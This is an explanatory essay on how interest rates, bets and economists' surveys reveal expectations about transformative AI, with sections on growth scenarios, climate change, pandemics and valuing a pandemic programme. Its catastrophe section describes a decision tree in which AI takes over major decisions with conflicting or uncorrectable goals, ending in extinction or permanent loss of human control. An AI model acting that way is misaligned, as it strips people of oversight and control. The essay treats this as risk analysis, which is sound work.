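Bond prices might reveal more about investors' expectations than a poll would, because investors have money at stake. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that real interest rates (rates adjusted for inflation) should rise if people expect AI to cause either explosive growth or human extinction.

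People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now. A student who is sure of a high salary later would rather borrow than live frugally and save. If everyone feels this way, there are many borrowers and few lenders, so interest rates have to rise until enough people are willing to lend. People who expect to be dead in ten years also have little reason to save. *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) adds that such beliefs should affect even US government bonds, which have no direct connection to AI.

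The usual formula for the case of growth is

r = ρ + γ × g

- r is the real interest rate.
- ρ (rho) is impatience, the extra return that people want for waiting a year even if they expect to be no richer.
- γ (gamma) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. If γ is 1, a person who becomes twice as rich values an extra dollar half as much.
- g is the expected yearly growth of consumption per person.

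With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%. If everyone were certain of 30% growth, the rate would be 31%. Real rates have been far below that, so investors don't regard explosive growth as certain and imminent.

Chow and colleagues first made the argument in January 2023, focusing on loans lasting 30 to 50 years. Real interest rates on these loans were low, so the three economists concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive for several decades or the markets were badly underestimating it.

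### How little a small probability changes

Suppose investors see a 10% chance that the economy will grow by 30% a year for the next ten years and a 90% chance that it will grow by 2% a year. Putting the average growth rate of 4.8% into the formula would raise the real interest rate by 2.8 percentage points, but the formula assumes that people are fairly sure about growth. When the two possible futures differ this much, it is better to work out what a bond is worth in each.

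Take a bond that pays one dollar, adjusted for inflation, in ten years, with γ equal to 1. Impatience can be left out because it adds nearly the same amount to the rate in every case. In the ordinary future, people are 1.22 times as rich when the bond pays out, so they value the dollar at 1 ÷ 1.22, or 82 cents in today's terms. In the explosive future they are 13.8 times as rich and value it at only 7 cents. The bond's price today is therefore

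0.9 × $0.820 + 0.1 × $0.073 ≈ $0.746

An investor who pays 74.6 cents now and receives a dollar in ten years earns about 3.0% a year. Without the 10% chance of explosive growth, the return would be 2.0%, so that chance raises the ten-year real rate by about one percentage point.

The increase is so small because a dollar is worth very little in the explosive future. Nearly all of the bond's value comes from the ordinary future, which has a 90% chance, so even infinite growth in the explosive one could lower the bond's price by no more than a tenth. Doubling γ to 2 raises the increase only from 0.98 to 1.09 points.

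The next table repeats the calculation for other probabilities. The last column gives the largest increase in the 30-year rate that any boom or extinction could cause, whenever it happened within those 30 years.

| Probability | Added to the ten-year rate by 30% growth | Added to the ten-year rate by extinction within ten years | Most that either could add to the 30-year rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.09 points | 0.10 points | 0.03 points |
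| 5% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 20% | 2.1 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 6.4 | 7.3 | 2.4 |

Interest rates can therefore help rule out a high probability of explosive growth in the near future. If investors gave it a 50% chance of starting now, the ten-year real rate would be more than six percentage points higher than otherwise. But interest rates can't be used to distinguish a 1% probability from a 5% one, because the difference of 0.4 percentage points is easily obscured by the effects of government borrowing and central bank policy. Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave growth above 10% a pooled 0.9% chance, which would be too small to detect in interest rates.

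Long-term rates are even less sensitive, because the same loss of value is spread over more years. A 10% chance of transformation within 30 years would add at most 0.4 points to the 30-year rate. So the low rates of January 2023 were good evidence that investors weren't nearly certain that AI would transform the economy, but weak evidence about whether they gave it a 10% chance. Timing also affects the ten-year rate, which would rise by 0.75 points if the explosive growth in the example began after five years instead of immediately, and not at all if it began after ten.

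The last two probability columns for the ten-year rate are also nearly identical. Even a clear rise in real rates would not show whether investors expected great wealth or feared extinction.

### Objections to reading interest rates this way

An objection published in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) is that the effect of growth on interest rates depends on the kind of growth. The formula fits growth that gives people more of what they already have. A tenth pair of shoes is worth less than the first, so richer people value an extra dollar less. But growth can also bring new goods. If AI led to a treatment that added 20 healthy years to a person's life, a dollar might be worth more in 2045 than it is now, and people who expected this would save more. Interest rates could then fall as investors became more optimistic about AI.

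The gains might also go to only a few people. In Korinek's AGI scenarios, wages collapse while output grows rapidly. A worker who expects that has a strong reason to save, whatever happens to average income. If such workers hold much of the economy's savings, their fear of losing their jobs could keep interest rates low, even if everyone agreed that explosive growth was coming.

The extinction part of the argument depends on people changing their plans because of the risk. Someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction still has a 90% chance of needing a pension, and may prefer to plan for the future in which the money matters. But the increase of about one point in the table requires only that savers care a tenth less about money they will have in ten years, not that they run up debts and spend everything now.

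AI could also raise interest rates without anyone expecting explosive growth, because companies borrow to build data centres. In February 2026 the Clark Center (2026) asked 44 economists how the AI boom would affect the neutral real interest rate over the next two years. The neutral rate neither speeds up the economy nor slows it down. According to Asia Business Daily's *'Kevin Warsh Is Wrong'*, 56% expected little effect (a change of less than 0.2 percentage points) and 32% expected a slightly higher rate. The two-year horizon limits what the poll can show about explosive growth, but a group that expected it soon would presumably have answered differently.

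Borrowing costs have risen in at least some countries since Chow and colleagues called long-term rates low. Lawrence, Serôdio and Stubbs (2026), in *Results from the UK growth survey 2026*, describe record borrowing costs for Britain in September 2026 and a "global bond crisis". They also mention high inflation, and lenders who expect inflation demand a higher rate to make up for it, so the rise is not a sign that investors have come to expect explosive growth. The rate in the formula excludes inflation, so the right figures to watch are yields on government bonds whose payments rise with prices.

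Bets on growth avoid some of these problems because they specify the outcome. In November 2026 EconoTimes reported a wager on whether real US GDP per person would rise by at least 15% in one year, measured from its previous peak, by the end of 2033. The economist Arnold Kling read the odds as four to one against. A person who stakes $1 to win $4 breaks even on average if the chance of winning is 20%, so the wager seems to imply that probability.

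But a bet needs two people who disagree. One presumably thinks the chance of a boom is above 20% and the other thinks it is below, and neither view has to be widely shared. As with bonds, it also matters how much the winnings would be worth to the winner. If the winner would be 50% richer in a boom, the $4 would be worth only about $2.67 to that person, who would find the bet attractive only if they put the chance of a boom above 27%.

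## How much probability goes to worlds where present institutions and hazards persist

The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues put the probability of an ordinary future at about 39%, 86% or 99%, depending on what counts as ordinary.

| What counts as ordinary | Probability | Worlds it includes | Worlds it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress by 2030 | 39% | AI stalls for good, or stalls until 2031 and then overtakes people | AI is somewhat better and the economy grows by 2.6% a year |
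| Slow or moderate AI progress by 2030 | 86% | AI could do the work of nearly all customer-service staff and taxi drivers | AI outperforms people at most work, but growth stays near 3% |
| US growth below 10% a year in 2045–49 | 99% | Growth of 9%, a boom that ends before 2045, or economic collapse | Growth of 10% or more in those five years |

The 39% and 86% are probabilities about technology, not growth. The 99% is the probability that growth stays below 10% a year. It comes from fitted curves that probably understate the extremes, and 10% is a very loose limit, since an economy that grew by 9% a year would be almost nine times as large after 25 years. The 99% also includes a 7% chance that the economy will shrink over the five years, which leaves about 92% for growth between zero and 10%.

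Incremental growth usually means 1% to 4% a year, which none of these figures matches. A curve drawn through the median economist's three percentiles for 2045–49 puts about 60% of the probability in that range, roughly a fifth below it and roughly a fifth above. The 60% is only an estimate, but it is the best single answer to how likely growth is to stay near its recent range.

### Four combinations of AI and growth

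A planner needs to consider AI capability and growth together, because a world with 3% growth and very capable AI differs from one with the same growth and today's AI. The next table combines economists' scenario weights with their pooled growth probabilities for 2045–49.

| Case | Closest match in the survey | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Limited AI, ordinary growth | Slow or moderate progress by 2030, growth of 0% to 10% | 79% |
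| Very capable AI, ordinary growth | Rapid progress by 2030, growth of 0% to 10% | 13% |
| Very capable AI, explosive growth | Rapid progress by 2030, growth above 10% | 0.7% |
| Growth cut short by catastrophe | The economy shrinks over the five years | 7% |

The remaining 0.2% is for growth above 10% without rapid progress by 2030.

These matches are approximate. AI that is limited in 2030 may be very capable by 2045, so part of the 79% probably belongs to very capable AI with ordinary growth. The economist who expected AI to reach the rapid scenario's level by 2050 in every case would move nearly all of the 79% to that category. Many authors define explosive growth as 30%, which would be much rarer in these forecasts than growth above 10%.

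Five-year growth rates are a less reliable sign of catastrophe than of the other scenarios. An economy can shrink over five years without a catastrophe, because of a long depression or a falling population. And if a war destroyed half of the economy in 2043, rebuilding could produce rapid growth in 2045–49.

### How catastrophe enters growth models

Most growth scenarios leave catastrophe out, although Korinek and colleagues say that it could be important in any of theirs. Growiec and Prettner include catastrophe from the start, in a decision tree with four questions:

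- Does transformative AI arrive, meaning AI that outperforms people at every economically valuable task? (probability p₁)
- If so, does it take over the most important decisions? (p₂)
- If it does, do its goals conflict with human wellbeing from the start? (p₃)
- If they don't, is the AI unable to correct its goals when circumstances change? (p₄)

Without transformative AI, the result is "more of the same". If AI arrives but people keep making the main decisions, growth rises without exploding. If AI takes over with good goals that it can correct, growth explodes and people benefit. The other branches end in human extinction or a permanent loss of control, with a total probability of

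p₁ × p₂ × [p₃ + (1 − p₃) × p₄]

Growiec and Prettner offer several sets of values, which they describe as illustrations rather than forecasts. The table shows all the branches for three of these sets.

| Their label | p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄ | More of the same | Capable AI, people in control | Explosive growth, people benefit | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radically Agnostic | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 25% | 6% | 19% |
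| Machines of Loving Grace | 100%, 30%, 30%, 50% | 0% | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| Nothing Ever Changes | 20%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 80% | 18% | 1.6% | 0.4% |

"Radically Agnostic" and "Machines of Loving Grace" give nearly the same probability to catastrophe, but one gives half of its probability to more of the same and the other gives it none. A person's estimate of extinction risk from AI therefore doesn't show how likely they think an ordinary future is.

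Growiec and Prettner also put the risk of extinction into the growth model itself. They multiply the value of each future year by the probability that people are still alive. If that risk is 0.2% a year, the chance of surviving 50 years is about 90%, so consumption in year 50 counts for about a tenth less than it would without the risk.

They then let the risk grow with the economy. A richer world run by AI might have deadlier weapons and engineered diseases, more greenhouse gases and toxic pollution, or people who have lost any say in their own lives. In one version, the yearly risk is proportional to the logarithm of consumption, and humanity's expected survival after an AI takeover is roughly

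√(π ÷ (2 × ε × g)) years

where g is the growth rate and ε (epsilon) is how strongly consumption raises the risk. If ε is 0.001, a value chosen only for illustration, expected survival is 177 years at 5% growth and 72 years at 30%. This version assumes that the AI does nothing to reduce the risk. In another formula that they discuss, spending on safety can offset the danger from higher consumption.

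The risk worth taking for faster growth depends on how much extra wealth benefits people who are already rich. Growiec and Prettner compare growth of 1.75% without an AI takeover to growth of 30% with one, and discount the future at 3% a year. If doubling a person's wealth halves the value of an extra dollar, a planner would accept up to a 45% chance of immediate extinction. If the value of an extra dollar falls somewhat faster, which they consider more realistic, the planner would accept at most 0.28%. (They write 0.0028% in the text, but the probability in their table is 0.0028, or 0.28%.) The acceptable risk drops so sharply because, in the second case, even unlimited wealth has only a limited value.

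### Ordinary growth with different institutions

The United States has already seen growth as fast as economists expect after rapid AI progress, but their forecasts for work and wealth in 2050 are further from recent experience.

If AI progresses rapidly, economists expect 55% of adults to participate in the labour force, meaning they have or want a job, compared with 59% if progress is slow. Karger and colleagues calculate that AI would account for roughly 10 million lost jobs. Some economists think participation could fall much further, and the group gave a 14% chance that it would be below 45%. They expect 57% of the labour force to work in service and care jobs, up from 46% in 2025, and the share in skilled trades and industrial jobs to fall from 13% to 8%.

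The richest tenth of households would own 80% of all wealth. They owned 71.2% in 2023, and their share has stayed between about 63% and 73% since the 1980s. At 80%, the average household in the top tenth would be 36 times as wealthy as the average household outside it, up from 22 times in 2023. The other nine tenths could still become richer. If total wealth grew by 3.5% a year for 25 years, their wealth would rise by about 60% despite their smaller share.

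Changes of this size would strain institutions that depend on wages. A pension system funded by payroll taxes would have about 7% fewer people paying in than under slow progress. In the extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues, the workers' share of income falls so far that a tax on wages would raise only about as much as it would without AI, even though the economy would be a third larger.

Karger and colleagues point out that both forecasts have historical parallels. Labor force participation was low before large numbers of women took paid jobs, and wealth was very unequal before the Second World War. American institutions have therefore coped with similar figures. But many women without paid jobs in the 1950s lived with a husband who had a job. An office worker who gives up looking for work in 2045 may live alone and need another source of income.

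Most economists in the survey seem to think familiar policies could handle AI's effects on workers. About 72% supported retraining programmes for affected workers, while only 14% supported a government job guarantee. But 37% supported a universal basic income, which would greatly change how Americans receive money.

### Can present institutions absorb AI?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known argument that existing institutions can cope with AI. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and reject the idea that it will become something like a separate species. They present "AI is normal technology" as a description of AI today, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat it. According to a course outline from Aalborg University, they predict that AI's effects will unfold over decades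 and that existing institutions are enough to keep people in control.

Their prediction relies on the time an invention takes to change how people live. In slides based on the essay, Narayanan uses programming as an example. Language models were the invention, and companies then turned them into products such as AI code editors. A few people have begun to make simple apps with these, but a world where everyone has software made just for them is still some way off. If each step takes years, courts, regulators and schools have time to adjust.

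A "normal" technology can still have large effects. Electricity is normal by this definition, and it led people to rebuild factories and cities and create new regulatory agencies. So Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about AI even if many of today's institutions look very different by 2050.

Critics think the comparison with electricity is wrong. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, but that is not evidence against the essay's prediction. Growiec and Prettner's stronger objection is that competition could make people give up control even if AI has no hostile intentions. Suppose a bank lets AI decide on loans, and its rivals have to do the same because their human loan officers are slower and cost more. Managers still sign the decisions but no longer understand them. GDP statistics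 would reflect the slightly cheaper loans but not the managers' loss of control.

Growiec and Prettner also argue that growth can't explode while people make the important decisions, because people are too slow. If so, ordinary growth is evidence that people are still in charge, but only weak evidence, because a shortage of power stations or nurses could keep growth at 3% long after managers, generals and ministers had stopped making their own decisions.

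Slow adoption also gives much less protection against misuse than against unemployment. AI has to spread through thousands of firms before it can transform the labour market, but a single group with a capable system might be able to start an epidemic. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* covers accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment, and recommends resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks. Better hospital ventilation, for instance, slows the spread of a disease whether it came from a bat or a laboratory.

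### Climate change

Economists have more detailed figures for climate change than for any other familiar hazard. In *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, Ye, Tol and Wang (2026) add AI to DICE, a widely used model in which economic output causes emissions, emissions cause warming, and warming reduces output. They compare a scenario in which AI affects growth about as much as earlier computers did with one in which it has the effect of a new industrial revolution.

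| | No added AI | AI like earlier computers | AI like an industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of world GDP per person in 2100 | 1.8% | 2.1% | 4.1% |
| Carbon dioxide emissions in 2100 (billion tonnes) | 61.8 | 76.2 | 111.1 |
| Extra warming by 2100 | – | 0.1°C | 0.8°C |
| Share of AI's economic gains lost to climate costs, weak policy | – | About a fifth | About a quarter |
| Same share with the best carbon tax | – | 3.6% | 1.1% |
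| Same share with warming limited to 2°C | – | 10.6% | 3.0% |

The emissions and warming figures assume weak climate policy, with an average world carbon price of $6 a tonne in 2020 that rises by 2.5% a year to only about $43 in 2100. Total warming in the industrial-revolution case would then reach 4.2°C.

AI raises emissions through the energy used by data centres and other AI equipment and by a larger economy, but it can also help to save energy. In the industrial-revolution case, AI equipment adds about 40 billion tonnes a year to emissions by 2100, the larger economy adds 21 billion, and AI's energy savings subtract only about 12 billion. Ye and colleagues also assume that AI helps people to adapt, for example through better flood warnings. They estimate that AI could eventually reduce the damage caused by 3°C of warming from 3.1% of world output to 1.8%.

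With slightly faster growth, the improved ability to adapt to climate change outweighs the extra emissions, so an additional tonne of carbon dioxide does less harm than it would without AI ($61 in 2025 instead of $84). With much faster growth, the extra emissions matter more, and by 2100 an additional tonne does $4,107 of harm under weak policy, compared with $492 without AI.

People are still better off with AI in both cases, because they lose only part of the gains. But the results suggest that AI growth will not make climate policy unnecessary. Good policy is worth more when AI is more powerful, because there is more to lose.

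Even in the faster case, growth of 4.1% per person is close to the top of the incremental range and far from explosive, so the study provides little evidence about growth of 30%. It also largely discounts the possibility that AI will transform clean energy. To offset its own emissions in the industrial-revolution case, AI would have to cut emissions per unit of output by about 90%. Ye and colleagues consider this unrealistic, but someone who expects the rapid scenario's revolutionary energy-storage materials might disagree. If growth became explosive, emissions could surge before such technology was ready, or a vastly richer world could pay to remove the carbon afterwards.

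### Pandemics and war

Comparable figures for pandemics and wars are hard to find. The closest work by economists is on whether faster growth makes a catastrophe more likely, and it treats the worst dangers as a group. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude in *Existential Risk and Growth* that if some dangerous technology already exists, the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and may be high. Their slides list nuclear weapons, biotechnology, climate change and AI among the hazards they have in mind.

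One reason is that faster growth shortens the dangerous period. Suppose the world faces a 0.2% yearly risk of an engineered pandemic that ends civilisation, until the world is four times as rich and can afford effective defences. At 2% growth this takes 70 years, and the total risk is 13%. At 10% growth it takes less than 15 years, and the total risk is 3%. The faster path would be more dangerous only if it raised the yearly risk almost fivefold. Richer societies may also choose to spend more on safety, because an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them.

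The argument is weaker for dangers that come from inventing things than for dangers that come from living with them. According to a passage from the paper quoted in the commentary *Strategy* (2026), if every risky experiment will happen eventually, doing them all sooner leaves the total risk unchanged. But if doing many at once makes each more dangerous, for example because regulators can't keep up, faster growth increases the risk. An earlier version by Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) also makes an exception for extreme policy failures.

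War may be such a failure. In a 2019 forum discussion of the first version, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter objected that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, however rich they are. On that view, 10% growth would not shorten the dangerous period, because rivals would not disarm as they grew richer. The objection applies much less to natural pandemics, where countries benefit from each other's vaccines and disease monitoring.

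In a world with limited AI and ordinary growth, natural pandemics and wars remain about as dangerous as their past record suggests. Very capable AI could change the danger even if growth stayed at 3%, since it could help people design both vaccines and weapons. With explosive growth, the same changes would come faster, and governments would have less time to respond.

### What a pandemic programme is worth

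Suppose a pandemic programme brings $10 billion of benefits in an incremental world and nothing in any other. Its expected value is $9.9 billion if incremental worlds have a 99% chance, $8.6 billion at 86%, and $3.9 billion at 39%. The expected value is therefore about 2.5 times as high under the loosest definition of an incremental world as under the strictest. If the programme cost $5 billion, it would be worth funding at 86% but not at 39%.

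The assumption that the programme is useless in other worlds is too strong. Fast growth takes time to arrive, and a pandemic could strike first. If the programme's benefits were spread evenly over 30 years and fast growth began after ten, people would still receive a third of them before anything changed. A more general formula is

expected value = benefit in incremental worlds × [w + (1 − w) × r]

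where w is the weight of incremental worlds and r is how much the programme is worth in other worlds, as a fraction of its worth in incremental ones.

| Worth in other worlds (r) | Value if w is 99% | Value if w is 86% | Value if w is 39% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $9.9 billion | $8.6 billion | $3.9 billion |
| One third | $9.9 billion | $9.1 billion | $5.9 billion |
| The same | $10 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
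| Twice as much | $10.1 billion | $11.4 billion | $16.1 billion |

With r at one third, the programme is worth its $5 billion cost under every definition. But r could be above one if AI made it easy to engineer a virus, and a lower chance of an incremental world would then be a reason to spend more on the programme. Or r could be close to zero after the first few years if AI could design, test and manufacture a vaccine within days, or if an AI catastrophe would kill the people the programme had saved.

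The right value of w depends on why the programme would stop being useful. If the reason is that AI would make much better vaccines, w depends on AI's abilities, and 86% is a reasonable starting point, though the AI of 2040 matters as much as the AI of 2030. If the reason is that a far richer world could buy the same protection later for a tiny share of its income, w depends on growth and is closer to 99%. The 39% would be appropriate only if AI that falls well short of human researchers were enough to make the programme obsolete.
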